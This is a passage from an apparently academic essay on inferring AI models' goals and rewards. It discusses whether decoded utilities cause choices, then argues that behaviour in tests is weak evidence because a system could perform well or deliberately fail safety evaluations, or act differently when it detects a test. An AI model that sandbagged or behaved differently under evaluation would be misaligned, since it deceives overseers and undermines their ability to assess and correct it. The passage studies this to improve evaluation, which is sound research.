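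Information can also be present in a network without guiding what it does. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) reports that language-model agents in a grid and in a simulated web shop encode how valuable each possible action is, but don't reliably choose the more valuable one. The experiments cover few kinds of task, and their linear methods may miss part of how the models choose. Still, the result is a reason for caution about the utilities that Mazeika and colleagues decoded from the activity of large models. These utilities predict the models' forced choices well, but it would take an intervention to show that they cause those choices.

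### Inferring a reward from tests

Arghal and colleagues give another reason not to rely on behaviour alone. A system with the wrong goals could behave well in a safety evaluation, or fail one on purpose, if that helped it achieve those goals. Even without a hidden plan, a language model can behave differently when something in the prompt reveals that it is a test. It may have learned to answer questions differently when they look like exam questions.

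Suppose a researcher compares two rewards, one that favours always helping the user and another that favours helping only when the prompt looks like a test. If all her prompts look like tests, both rewards predict the same answers.

The reward for helping only in tests is another switching reward, and more tests of the same kind can't rule it out. A researcher needs prompts that the model can't tell apart from ordinary use, or records of what it does in ordinary use. She could also look for internal activity that differs between tests and ordinary use and check whether changing it changes the model's behaviour. Without such evidence, the reward she infers may fit every answer she has collected and still predict incorrectly what the model does for its users.
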